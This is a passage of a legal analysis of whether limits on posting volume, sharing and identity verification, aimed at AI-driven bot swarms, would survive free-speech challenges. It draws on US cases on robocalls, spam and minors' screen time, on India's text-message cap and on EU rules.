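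She answers the listeners' argument by saying that the cases on the right to receive information involved human speakers. She cites a court that refused to recognise a right to listen to captive monkeys, and *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue over censorship of others merely because they would have liked to listen. But *Murthy* concerned who may bring a case, and if a law limited a customer's own chatbot, the customer could probably show a specific loss. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* objects more broadly that denying protection to AI-generated content would leave human agency out of a new form of communication.

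A swarm's operator could also argue that publishing the posts is speech, whoever wrote them, just as people have the right to hand out pamphlets written by others. Even Salib accepts that a user can adopt a model's suggestions as their own, so the argument would be weakest for an operator who had never seen the posts.

### The platform's own rights

A law could impose a cap on users or require platforms to enforce one. The second is more practical, but platforms have speech rights too. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws covered. A majority also said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper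 does.

The majority did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, considered the result protected when people decide what to exclude and software carries out the decision. But she questioned whether any person makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners merely tell an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to work out what that means. The judge in Garcia's case relied on Justice Barrett's passage about AI.

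Together, these remarks suggest that the more a platform leaves to automatic ranking, the weaker its objection to a legal limit on spread. A feed that shows people whatever they click on may express no view for the law to interfere with. A platform that promotes a story because its staff think it important has a much stronger objection, because a law that stopped the story at 10,000 shares would override their judgement.

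### The right to speak without a name

In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio opposing a school tax. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the law under which she was fined. It held that the First Amendment protects an author's decision to remain anonymous, whether the author fears retaliation or simply wants privacy.

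A limit per person requires a way to recognise the same person twice. An earlier essay on bot-labelling laws, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns that platforms under legal pressure would make suspected bots prove their identity, which would unmask people who need anonymity, such as journalists and survivors of domestic violence. Personhood credentials would avoid most of this because the platform never learns a name, so a court might find that they satisfy *McIntyre*.

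*Watchtower* is a more serious obstacle. Stratton's permit was free, but the Court objected to making people approach the government before they could talk to their neighbours. Someone who must enrol with a tax authority before posting is in a similar position, even if the authority cannot see what they post later. Private issuers would help, as long as they did not need government approval.

The Court became more tolerant of identity checks in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify that visitors are adults. It reasoned that states may keep such material from children and need a way to do so. But states have no similar power to keep political posts from people who lack a credential.

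### Four rules under the test

A posting cap that applied to everybody, whatever the topic, would probably face intermediate scrutiny. The state's difficulty would be showing that the cap did not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. In the earlier example, a cap of 50 posts a day caught five people for every bot. A cap of several hundred a day would be much more likely to survive because it would affect very few people, though it would stop only the fastest bots. If the law let people buy a higher limit, as X does, the state would struggle to argue that it needed the cap to prevent congestion.

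A cap that applied only to bots would not affect nearly all human speakers and would benefit most from the arguments about machine speech. A law that treats some speakers differently is not automatically content-based, and the *TikTok* ruling allows a distinction based on a special characteristic, which here would be speed. Sunstein considers a ban on deepfakes content-neutral because it depends on how an image was made, not on its content, and the same reasoning fits a limit on automated posts.

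The definition of a bot would cause more trouble. The Knight Institute's essay on bot labels points out that a law aimed at automation in general could cover scheduled posts and the voice-typing software that some disabled people use. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, avoids this by covering only accounts where a person produces none or almost none of the posts, and only when the bot deceives people in order to sell something or influence a vote. The essay praises that narrowness, but a law that depends on whether a post aims to influence a vote could be challenged under *Reed*. A volume rule that covered bots posting on any subject would avoid this problem but would also cover parody accounts and earthquake alerts.

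A spread limit mainly restricts humans, since they do most of the sharing. *Buckley* treated audience size as part of the quantity of expression, while *Ward* and *Kovacs* upheld rules that left speakers with smaller audiences. A law modelled on WhatsApp's one-chat limit would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, because people could still forward a message as often as they liked with a little more effort.

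A ceiling on engagement, like the one Tam proposes, would be much more vulnerable. Besides the platform's rights under *Moody*, the state would have to deal with *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), in which the Court struck down a parade fee that rose with the expected cost of policing a hostile crowd. The Court held that listeners' reactions are not a content-neutral basis for regulation, and likes and shares are reactions. A state could answer that the county's officials had to predict how people would respond to a message, while a platform only counts responses. No court has decided whether that difference is enough.

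A cap per verified person would be the most effective of the four against fake accounts, and the government has to show that its rule works. It would also burden speech the most, since people would have to enrol before speaking and those without a credential might be unable to speak. A law that required a credential for all posting would probably fail. A law that let everybody post but reserved automatic recommendation for people with credentials would be easier to defend, though it would again interfere with how platforms arrange their feeds.

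The same cap would be legally safest in a public consultation. The government runs the comment system, and the Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the Constitution does not require officials to listen to any particular person. An agency could accept one comment from each verified resident, or count only verified comments, without limiting what anyone says elsewhere. If it also let people without credentials comment in person, that would largely answer the objection from *Watchtower*.

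## How have bulk-message, robocall and time-limit laws fared in US courts?

For more than thirty years, US courts have ruled on challenges to laws on recorded phone calls, bulk email and, most recently, the hours children spend online. Governments have usually won when the law depended on how a message reached people and lost when it depended on what the message was about. Numerical limits in these laws have rarely decided the outcome.

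### Jaynes and the 10,000-email felony

On three days in July 2003, Jeremy Jaynes sent 12,197, 24,172 and 19,104 unsolicited emails from his home in Raleigh, North Carolina, to customers of America Online (AOL). The emails advertised a way to claim FedEx refunds, a "Penny Stock Picker" and a "History Eraser". According to Agee (2008), the Virginia Supreme Court opinion in *Jeremy Jaynes v. Commonwealth of Virginia*, police found discs in his house with more than 176 million email addresses, as well as AOL customer data that a former employee had stolen.

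Jaynes had falsified the domain names his emails appeared to come from. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (McDonnell, McCullough and colleagues, 2008), Virginia's later appeal to the US Supreme Court, explains that email providers' filters look for any single domain or internet address that sends many messages. A spammer who uses many false ones therefore looks like many small senders.

Virginia, where AOL had its servers, prosecuted him. Its law made it a misdemeanour to falsify routing information while sending unsolicited bulk email, and a felony if the email went to more than 10,000 recipients in 24 hours, 100,000 in 30 days or a million in a year. These thresholds were a hundred times those for the criminal offences in CAN-SPAM, the federal email law.

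Each of Jaynes's mailings crossed the daily threshold. A jury convicted him of three felonies, and he received three consecutive three-year sentences. The Digital Media Law Project calls him the first person in the United States convicted of a felony for spamming. If he had spread the same 55,473 emails evenly over six days, he would have sent about 9,250 a day, stayed below all three thresholds and committed only misdemeanours.

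Jaynes argued that the law was overbroad, meaning that it also punished a substantial amount of speech that the First Amendment protects, and that courts should therefore not enforce it against anyone. He did not claim that his own advertisements were protected. In February 2008 the Virginia Supreme Court held that he had no right to raise the overbreadth argument, because state courts could set their own rules about who may do so. According to Kim, in *Supreme Court of Virginia Invalidates Virginia's Anti-Spam Statute As Overbroad*, the court later recognised that a state may widen that right but may not shrink it below the constitutional minimum. The court reheard the case, a step The Washington Times (2008) called rare, and in September ruled unanimously for Jaynes.

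A computer that sends an email has to state its internet address and domain name, and public registers connect both to their owners' contact details. The court concluded from this that the only way to send an anonymous email was to give a false address and domain name, so a ban on false routing information was in effect a ban on anonymous bulk email. The ban covered every subject, including politics and religion, so the court applied strict scrutiny. Virginia had wanted to stop commercial spam, and nothing in the record suggested that political or religious bulk email had raised providers' costs. The court noted that emailing the Federalist Papers anonymously as "Publius" would have broken the law.

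The claim that anonymity required false routing information was questionable even then. Someone could open a free webmail account under an invented name and stay anonymous, while the routing information accurately showed the webmail company's servers. But few such services would have let a new customer send 10,000 emails a day.

Virginia also compared the offence to trespassing on AOL's equipment, but the court noted that the law applied even if a provider was willing to accept false addresses. The state asked the court to read the law as excluding lawful non-commercial email, but the court declined to rewrite it. In their petition to the US Supreme Court, McDonnell and colleagues complained that the Virginia court had never asked whether anyone sent political spam, or how often. They counted ten other states with laws that applied to all spam regardless of content. The Supreme Court declined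 to hear the case in 2009.

The Virginia Supreme Court treated the 10,000-recipient threshold only as something prosecutors had to prove to obtain a felony conviction. It did not hold that the number was too low or that a state may not punish people more severely for sending more. It also left open Jaynes's argument that the law was too vague. But the threshold did not keep the court from striking down the law, because it counted anonymous political mailings the same way as advertisements. Virginia's legislature later limited the offence to commercial email and kept the thresholds.

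### Robocalls and the choice of words

Six federal appeals decisions show how much the definition of a robocall matters. Each appeals court, called a circuit, covers a group of states.

| Case | Calls the law restricted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Moser v. FCC* (Ninth Circuit, 1995) | Recorded calls to homes without consent | Upheld |
| *Van Bergen v. Minnesota* (Eighth Circuit, 1995) | Recorded calls without consent | Upheld |
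| *Patriotic Veterans v. Zoeller* (Seventh Circuit, 2017) | Recorded calls without consent, in Indiana | Upheld |
| *Gresham v. Swanson* (Eighth Circuit, 2017) | The Minnesota law again | Court refused to block it |
| *Cahaly v. LaRosa* (Fourth Circuit, 2015) | Recorded calls with a consumer or political message, in South Carolina | Struck down |
| *Victory Processing v. Fox* (Ninth Circuit, 2019) | Recorded calls for any of five purposes, including sales, polling and political campaigns, in Montana | Struck down |

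Richard Van Bergen, a candidate for governor of Minnesota, wanted to campaign with recorded phone calls. State law allowed these only if the recipient had agreed or a live operator first asked permission. It exempted schools calling parents, employers calling staff about their shifts, and callers with an existing business or personal relationship with the recipient. Van Bergen argued that these exemptions favoured some speech over other speech. The Eighth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the exemptions covered people who had probably already accepted such calls, whatever the calls were about.

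In 2015 the Supreme Court's decision in *Reed* made it easier to show that a law was content-based. Victor Gresham, a political consultant, then brought a new challenge to the Minnesota law, and the Eighth Circuit reached much the same conclusion as before. The Seventh Circuit took the same view of Indiana's similar exemptions.

*Moser* concerned the ban on recorded calls in the TCPA, the federal robocall law. The FCC had exempted non-commercial calls to homes, but the Ninth Circuit noted that Congress had not required this exemption and that the plaintiffs had not challenged the FCC's rule. The court added that Congress could reduce the number of sales calls without ending them all, and could restrict automated calls even though businesses preferred them because they were cheap.

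Police arrested Robert Cahaly, a Republican consultant, under South Carolina's robocall law over six recorded political calls in 2010. Prosecutors dropped the charges and he sued. The Fourth Circuit struck down the law, finding that a recorded call on another subject would have been just as intrusive but legal. It suggested that the state could instead restrict calling hours, require callers to identify themselves or keep a do-not-call list. Montana lost for a similar reason, because its lawmakers had tried to list the worst kinds of robocall and the list made the law content-based.

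The laws that courts upheld are much stricter than a cap on the number of messages. In Minnesota, one recorded call to a stranger without permission can be illegal, whereas the FCC's rule for home lines lets a campaign make three a month to each home. It would be odd if a state could forbid political robocalls to strangers altogether but could not limit a campaign to three each. But this argument applies only to messages that a state could ban outright. Courts give people special protection from intrusions at home, such as recorded calls, whereas people see social media posts in a feed they have chosen to open.

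### The exemption the Supreme Court removed

In 2015 Congress amended the TCPA's ban on robocalls to mobile phones to allow calls collecting debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. The American Association of Political Consultants, whose members wanted to make political robocalls, sued. It argued that Congress now favoured debt collectors' speech over political speech, and that the courts should therefore strike down the whole ban.

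In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), six of the nine justices agreed that the robocall ban's exemption for collecting government debt violated the First Amendment. Seven decided to remove the exemption and keep the ban, so the consultants still could not make their calls. The ban had worked without the exemption for 24 years, and the wider statute contained a severability clause, which tells courts to preserve the rest of a law if they strike down one part. Justice Gorsuch, joined on this point by Justice Thomas, objected that the remedy punished debt collectors, who were not part of the case, and gave nothing to the people who had sued.

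If a legislature exempts emergency posts from a posting cap, a court might therefore strike down the exemption and keep the cap. Legislatures would be unwise to rely on this outcome, because the exemption may be what makes the cap tolerable. Without it, local officials' flood warnings might count towards the limit.

### Lists, inboxes and the evidence for each

The national do-not-call registry, which opened in 2003, bars most sales calls to people who sign up but lets charities and political campaigns call them. A federal judge in Colorado struck the registry down in September 2003 because it treated charities better than businesses. In *Mainstream Marketing v. FTC* (2004), the Tenth Circuit reversed the ruling. It accepted the government's interests in protecting privacy at home and protecting consumers from fraudulent or abusive sales calls, and found evidence that commercial callers invaded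 privacy and committed fraud or abuse more than charities or campaigns did.

The court also relied on the fact that the registry restricted calls only to people who had asked not to receive them. Households had registered more than 50 million numbers by then. A posting cap would also limit posts to people who wanted them.

In 2003, White Buffalo Ventures, which ran a dating site aimed at students at the University of Texas, obtained email addresses from the university through a public-records request and sent bulk advertisements to them. The university received complaints, asked the company to stop and, when it refused, blocked its emails. The company argued that the block conflicted with CAN-SPAM and, because the university is a public body, violated the First Amendment.

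In *White Buffalo Ventures v. University of Texas* (2005), the Fifth Circuit ruled for the university, holding that blocking the emails was a reasonable way to save users' time. The university also argued that the block protected its servers from overload, but the court was not persuaded that this justified it. A legislature that defended a posting cap as a way to relieve strain on servers, which is X's stated reason for its own cap, would therefore need measurements of that strain.

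### An hour a day for Virginia's under-16s

The newest numerical limits apply to how much people receive instead of how much they send. Since 1 January 2026, Virginia law has required social media platforms to find out which users are under 16 and limit them to one hour a day on each service, unless a parent changes the limit. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $7,500. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, YouTube and Reddit, sued.

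On 27 February 2026, Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted a preliminary injunction in *NetChoice v. Jones*, which stops Virginia from enforcing its law limiting children to an hour on social media platforms while the case continues. Virginia had argued that the limit was content-neutral because children could look at whatever they liked during their hour. Giles disagreed because the law's definition of a social media platform left out services that mainly offer news, sports, entertainment, online shopping or games, so someone had to look at a service's subject matter to know whether the limit applied.

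The law also exempted material that a service selected itself rather than material posted by users. Virginia's lawyers explained that binge-watching the cartoon *Bluey* did not pose the same mental health concerns as scrolling through Instagram. Giles took this as evidence that the state preferred some content to other content.

Giles accepted that protecting children was a compelling interest but found the law badly matched to it. Under the law, a child could watch a long religious programme on a streaming service but would have to stop watching an online church service on YouTube after an hour. Parents could already restrict their children's phones. Virginia replied that many parents did not use the controls, and Giles suggested that the state could teach them how.

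She also found that the law would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny. It burdened too many people by requiring adults to prove their age, but it exempted gaming, which the World Health Organization recognises as a possible source of addiction.

A legislature could delete the gaming exemption and the list of subjects, but Giles's other objection would be harder to meet. She thought a state could help enforce a limit that a parent had set, but could not impose its own limit and leave parents to lift it. She did not consider whether one hour was the right amount, and by her reasoning a three-hour limit would be just as vulnerable.

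Virginia appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which had struck down Arlington County's limit of two yard signs and later ruled for Cahaly. On 24 August 2026 a divided panel refused to let the state enforce the law during the appeal, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). When the court heard the appeal in late October, one judge said the law had a "big brother atmosphere" and suggested he would uphold the injunction, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*.

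### California's limit on personalised feeds

California also sets a default of one hour a day for minors, but its law, SB 976, applies the limit to "addictive" feeds, which use data about the viewer to choose other users' posts, instead of to whole platforms. A teenager who reached the limit could still search for videos or look at posts from creators they had expressly asked to see. Platforms need a parent's consent to show such a feed at all to a user they know is a minor, and from 2027 they will have to assess users' ages.

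NetChoice challenged this law too. Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, wrote for the Ninth Circuit that the law as a whole was not content-based, although it exempts sites where users only buy things or review products. He called this a close question. The Supreme Court treats laws about soliciting business as content-neutral, and he thought the exemption described that activity. Virginia's law also exempted online shopping, but in a list with news, sports and entertainment, which are harder to describe as activities.

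The Ninth Circuit then considered two of the law's other default settings for minors. One hid the number of likes and shares on a post. The court held that this setting was content-based because it banned a particular piece of information, and that it would probably fail strict scrutiny. AI swarms can use fake likes to make an opinion look popular, so a legislature might want platforms to hide the count from everyone. The ruling suggests that such a law would be hard to defend.

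The other default made minors' accounts private, so that only people connected to them could see their posts. The court treated this as content-neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors who cannot seek the approval of a worldwide audience will probably spend less time online. The ruling is one of the closest precedents for a legal limit on spread, because the default restricts how many people a post can reach, regardless of its content. But the default applies only to minors, and a parent can switch it off.

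The Ninth Circuit did not settle whether the limits on feeds were constitutional, because the answer depended on how each company's software worked. Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, therefore sued separately. On 5 August 2026, the federal trial judge Davila refused to block those limits, including the one-hour default, in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bonta* (Davila, 2026). The companies had argued that their feeds expressed a message, roughly that the user would find these posts interesting. Davila replied that the software only predicted what would keep people watching, and called the result "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

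Davila distinguished this from removing posts that break a platform's rules, which he accepted can be expressive. In one of his examples, reported in Stanciuc (2026), *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, a platform shows someone cat videos because its software predicts that the person will watch them, whether or not its directors have any opinion about cats. Human employees had chosen to maximise engagement, but he did not think that made the feeds expressive.

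Two weeks later, he declined to suspend the rules during the companies' appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports the companies, argues in Mackey's *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (2026) that the law stops teenagers from receiving other people's posts. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, also objects that the law makes it harder for minors to find lawful material they enjoy. This is a stronger objection than the platforms' own, because even if a feed expresses nothing of the platform's own, the posts in it are still other people's speech.

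Davila found that the companies had not shown that the limit probably violated anyone's First Amendment rights, so California did not have to justify choosing one hour. In December 2024, he had blocked a different kind of time limit, default settings that restricted minors' access and notifications at certain hours, and California did not appeal.

Other recent decisions on children's access have favoured the states, although the laws at issue do not limit time. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit restored an Ohio law that requires parental consent for users under 16. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, criticise the ruling for relying on alarming anecdotes about social media and omitting evidence that complicates the picture. In October the Eleventh Circuit sided with Georgia and then Florida.

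Florida's case is more relevant because its law identifies platforms partly by hours of use. One condition is that at least 10% of daily users under 16 spend an average of two hours or more a day on the service. MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026) quotes the court's observation that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected". A threshold based on hours of use does not depend on a platform's politics, and it avoids the list of subjects that caused problems for Virginia's law.

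### Drafting a cap from these cases

A state that wants to stop flooding might limit each user of a large platform to 500 posts a day. The law could define a large platform by its number of users, much as Florida's law used hours of use. Any exemptions could be based on relationships, as Minnesota's were, for example by not counting posts in a private group whose members have all agreed to join. The law should also include a severability clause.

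A state could not limit the cap to political posts without repeating South Carolina's and Montana's mistake. Limiting it to advertising would be legally safer, as the do-not-call registry and the University of Texas's block show, but would not cover political swarms. A cap meant for swarms therefore has to cover posts about football and recipes too, and the state must justify restricting those. *Jaynes* suggests that figures on commercial spam would not be enough, so the state would need evidence that large numbers of posts cause harm whatever their subject.

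The cap would also need a rule to stop people from evading it with extra accounts. A ban on registering under a false name would closely resemble the law that the court struck down in Jaynes. The state could instead limit each person to 500 posts in total, whatever names they used, and leave investigators to prove that the accounts had one owner. Nobody would have to give up a pseudonym in advance, but the rule would catch few operators.

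Even for a carefully drafted cap, no court appears to have decided how low a numerical limit on electronic messages can go before it restricts too much speech. A challenge to the FCC's limit of three recorded calls a month, which has applied to political groups since 2023, would be the most natural test. Courts also appear not to have decided whether people's protection from intrusion at home extends to their social media feeds. The ruling in *White Buffalo* protected email readers' time, but only from advertising.

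The Ninth Circuit's decision on the companies' appeal may affect limits on spread more than limits on posting. If the court agrees with Davila, platforms will find it harder to object to limits on spread. People who wrote the posts could still object, and neither Davila nor the Ninth Circuit has considered a law that limits the reach of an adult's posts.

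## What happened when other countries limited volume?

For almost ten months, a regulation in India limited how many texts anyone could send in a day, and judges there ruled on that limit.

### India's limit on text messages

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) created a do-not-call registry in 2007 to stop telemarketers from sending unwanted messages, but by early 2010 people were making about 65,000 complaints a month. Telemarketers who registered with the government had to respect the do-not-call list, but others could buy an ordinary SIM card with a cheap bundle of texts and ignore it.

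In May 2010, TRAI asked the public whether a daily cap per phone number would force these senders to register. It suggested setting the cap high enough not to affect normal users. About 53 people and organisations responded and only four favoured a cap, according to the Delhi High Court's later judgment on the cap, *Telecom Watchdog vs Union Of India & Another* (Sikri, 2012). Critics warned that telemarketers would buy more SIM cards. The two state-owned phone companies also thought a cap would not help.

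TRAI went ahead, and from 27 September 2011 phone companies could not let a customer send more than 100 texts a day from one SIM. Customers with monthly bills could instead send 3,000 a month. After students objected, TRAI doubled both limits before the end of the year without a new consultation.

The limit did not apply to registered telemarketers, or to banks and other companies sending customers information about their transactions. In January 2012, TRAI (2012) also exempted texts from one machine to another and from people to machines, because businesses needed them for their operations. Companies could therefore keep sending texts in bulk, while a private person had to stop at 200. Kothari (2012) notes in *Free speech in telecommunications* that disability groups had objected to the cap because people with hearing disabilities relied on texts to communicate.

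### Personal and commercial texts

Telecom Watchdog, a campaign group, challenged the cap in the Delhi High Court. Its lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, relied on two Supreme Court decisions about newspapers. In *Sakal Papers* (1962), the Court struck down rules that limited how many pages a newspaper could print at a given price, and held that free speech protects the volume of circulation as well as the content. In *Bennett Coleman* (1972), a case about government limits on newsprint and page counts, the Court treated the freedom to print any number of pages, for any number of readers, as an integral part of free speech. These cases are India's closest equivalent to *Buckley*, the US decision on election spending.

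The High Court recorded Bhushan's argument, but in its own reasoning it asked whether the cap matched its purpose and did not discuss the newspaper cases. India's constitution lets the state restrict speech only on eight listed grounds, including public order, defamation and incitement to an offence. The general public interest is not one of them.

The judges first considered commercial texts. They relied on a 1960 Supreme Court decision that purely commercial advertising is not protected speech. They added that even if it were protected, TRAI's cap would be a reasonable restriction, because unwanted advertisements invade people's privacy and waste their time.

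On 13 July 2012, the court upheld the cap for unsolicited commercial texts and struck it down for all others, including personal and political ones. TRAI's consultation and its stated reason for the cap concerned only unwanted advertising. The court found that TRAI had treated other texts the same way, and that restricting them served none of the listed grounds.

The reasoning on advertising was already open to question, because the Supreme Court had held in 1995 that free speech covers commercial advertisements. The later ruling also turned a volume rule into a content rule, since phone companies would have to know which texts were advertisements.

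The court accepted that personal texts can also invade privacy, and it left TRAI free to write a separate rule to protect recipients. It did not establish a right to send unlimited personal texts.

### A tribunal objects to counting

Four days later, the telecommunications appeals tribunal, TDSAT, ruled on a separate challenge by Aditya Thackeray, who led the youth wing of the political party Shiv Sena and used texts to reach his followers. TDSAT's *Aditya Thackeray Vs. Telecom Regulatory Authority of India* (2012) went further than the High Court in criticising the number itself. The tribunal held that TRAI could not limit the number of texts in the name of privacy, because it controlled neither their content nor the hours when people could send them.

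A US court would probably have drawn the opposite lesson, because US courts review a law less strictly if it ignores content. Indian law gives such laws no similar advantage. Several of India's eight grounds for restricting speech concern what the speech says, and a rule that only counts messages is hard to fit under any of them.

The cap was also a poor way to protect privacy because it counted the texts each person sent, not the texts each person received. Someone could send 199 texts to one unwilling person without breaking the limit, but could not send one invitation each to 201 friends.

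The tribunal found no evidence that people had complained about the number of texts they got from other private citizens, and no survey showing they wanted a limit. It thought phone companies had the technology to find unregistered telemarketers directly. It pointed out that a person could hold nine SIM cards without attracting the monitoring that applied to bulk customers. At 200 texts per card, that person could send 1,800 a day. Political organisers had more to lose from the cap, and the tribunal noted that the organisers of a 2011 protest in Delhi had relied on mass texting. It also cited a Cairo court that had cancelled Egyptian restrictions on bulk texts in November 2010.

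### An appeal with no published outcome

TRAI appealed the tribunal's decision, and on 3 December 2012 the Supreme Court of India suspended that decision while the appeal continued (*Telecom Regul. Auth. of India versus Aditya Thackeray*, 2012). NDTV's *Limit of 200 SMS-es per day reintroduced by Supreme Court* (2012) reported that the cap was back in force for everyone. But the Supreme Court's order did not mention the High Court's judgment, which had separately struck down the cap for personal texts, so it is unclear whether the cap legally applied to those texts again.

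Soon afterwards, in another case, the Supreme Court held that the tribunal has no power to hear challenges to TRAI's regulations. That may be enough to overturn the tribunal's ruling for Thackeray, even if its reasoning was sound, but it does not affect the High Court's judgment.

The appeal was still pending eleven years later. On 22 November 2023, the Supreme Court of India ordered TRAI to file the relevant regulations, with another hearing due after two weeks (*Telecom Regul. Auth. of India versus Aditya Thackeray*, 2023). The Court was also hearing a second petition, which was probably TRAI's challenge to the High Court's judgment, since Bhushan appeared at the hearing. No final decision appears to have followed. The outcome now matters mainly as a precedent, because TRAI repealed the regulations containing the cap in 2018.

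### Twelve minutes of advertising an hour

Indian judges have been more willing to accept quantity limits on businesses. Television channels may show at most 12 minutes of advertisements per clock hour. Broadcasters challenged the rule, citing *Sakal Papers* and *Bennett Coleman*, and argued that less advertising would leave them less money for programmes.

In May 2026, the Delhi High Court rejected these arguments in *9X Media Pvt. Ltd. & Ors versus Telecom Regulatory Authority of India* (2026). The judges described the rule as a neutral limit on the quantity of advertising, because it did not ban any type of advertisement. They treated the loss of revenue mainly as a restriction on business, which the constitution allows in the interests of the general public. They also reasoned that broadcasters use the airwaves, a scarce resource that the state holds for the public.

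TRAI had made the same argument about airwaves to defend its cap on texts. The tribunal rejected it because customers pay licensed companies for the right to send messages. The television ruling would therefore support a limit on paid promotion on social media more strongly than a limit on what people post themselves.

### Charging for the 101st text

While its cap faced legal challenges, TRAI also tried to limit volume through prices. From November 2012, phone companies could discount only the first 100 texts a day from each SIM and had to charge at least 50 paise (half a rupee, about one US cent at the time) for each text after that.

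A person who sent 1,000 texts in a day from one SIM would pay at least 450 rupees for the last 900. Someone who split the same texts evenly among ten SIMs would avoid the higher price. The charge therefore had the same weakness as the cap, and the cost of extra SIMs mattered more than the price per text.

TRAI's *The Telecommunication Tariff (Sixty Fifth Amendment) Order, 2020* explains why the regulator abandoned the charge. Complaints about unwanted commercial messages were still rising in 2017. They might have risen faster without the charge, but it clearly had not solved the problem. It was also expensive for bulk senders who were not advertising anything, such as Indian Railways, which texted staff about train operations, maintenance and safety.

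Some of those consulted wanted to keep the minimum price alongside newer rules. They feared that telemarketers would return to ordinary SIMs, and one phone company argued that high prices for a few heavy users helped pay for everyone else's cheap texts. TRAI answered that phone companies do not examine the content of texts, so any advance restriction would have to apply to everyone and might do more harm than good. It removed the minimum price in June 2020.

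### Letting complaints decide

TRAI's 2018 rules require businesses to register before sending bulk commercial messages. Businesses must also register their sender names and message templates, so phone companies can block texts that do not match.

If ten different people complained about an unregistered sender within seven days, TRAI required the phone company to limit that sender to 20 texts and 20 calls a day while the company investigated. This limit was much stricter than the 2011 cap, but it applied only to senders who had drawn that many complaints.

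In February 2025, TRAI lowered the threshold to five complaints in ten days, about a third of the previous rate. It also gave phone companies five days to act instead of 30. After a first violation, they must block outgoing calls and texts from all the sender's numbers for 15 days. A repeat offender loses every number, with every phone company, for a year. Buying more SIMs offers less protection against this penalty than it did against the cap, because phone companies check customers' identity documents and can link SIMs registered to the same person.

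There is some evidence that disconnection works. In August 2024, TRAI told phone companies to disconnect unregistered telemarketers. Monthly complaints about unregistered senders then fell 29%, from about 189,000 to 135,000 by January 2025. This happened before the threshold was lowered from ten complaints to five, so it can't show whether the lower threshold works better. Spammers may also have moved to internet messaging apps, which TRAI's complaint figures don't cover.

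A complaint threshold works well against advertising because people usually recognise an advertisement and know whether they asked for it. An AI swarm that befriends its targets would attract few complaints. Opponents of an unpopular speaker could also coordinate complaints, so a similar rule for political messages would need a careful investigation before any penalty.

### The European Union sets duties instead of numbers

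The European Union's Digital Services Act requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year how their systems could harm elections, public debate or people's rights. It doesn't set a limit on the number of posts. The assessment must consider whether the service could be manipulated through automation or inauthentic use, such as fake accounts. Services must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

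A platform could respond by capping posts, looking for coordinated accounts, or changing what it recommends. This flexibility suits a problem that changes quickly, and platforms know much more than legislators do about how often people post. But a platform cannot be sure in advance what will satisfy the Commission, and users cannot easily tell whether it has done enough.

The Act does mention quantity in a few places. Platforms normally have to explain to a user why they removed or demoted a post, but not if the post is "deceptive high-volume commercial content". They must also temporarily suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal material, considering both the number of illegal posts and their share of everything the person posts. Volume counts against a user only when combined with deception or illegality, much as in the criminal part of CAN-SPAM, the US email law.

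The Commission has begun to use its powers against inauthentic activity. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign involving about 25,000 accounts. Eleven days later, the Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had done enough to limit such manipulation. That many accounts could publish 1.25 million posts a day without breaking a cap like X's if each posted 50 times.

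In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for selling blue checkmarks without proper identity checks, which it considered deceptive. The Digital Services Act does not require platforms to verify users, but they may not mislead people into thinking they have. The decision did not forbid X from selling higher posting limits.

An EU country would struggle to impose its own cap on platforms based elsewhere in the EU. Austria tried to apply a general law on content moderation to Google, Meta and TikTok, whose European companies are in Ireland. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may not impose such general obligations on online services established in another member state. X's European company is also in Ireland, so a cap on X would probably have to come from Ireland or the EU itself.

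### What proportionality would require

European governments also have to respect the European Convention on Human Rights, whose test for limits on speech differs from the one US courts use. Article 10 allows a restriction if the law sets it out clearly, it pursues one of the aims listed in the Convention and it is necessary in a democratic society. To decide whether a restriction is necessary, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to its aim. The Court gives governments little room to restrict political speech, but it does not apply separate tests to content-based and content-neutral laws.

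The spending limit in *Bowman v. United Kingdom* (1998) comes closest to a volume rule. British law barred people other than candidates and their agents from spending more than £5 on publications to promote a candidate during an election. Prosecutors charged Phyllis Bowman, an anti-abortion campaigner, under this law after she had about 25,000 leaflets distributed in Halifax. The Court found a violation of Article 10 by 14 votes to six, because the limit was so low that it amounted to an almost complete ban.

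However, the Court accepted that the government could try to keep candidates on an equal footing. A European government could therefore defend a posting cap as a way to stop a few prolific speakers from drowning out everyone else, an aim that the US Supreme Court rejected in *Buckley*.

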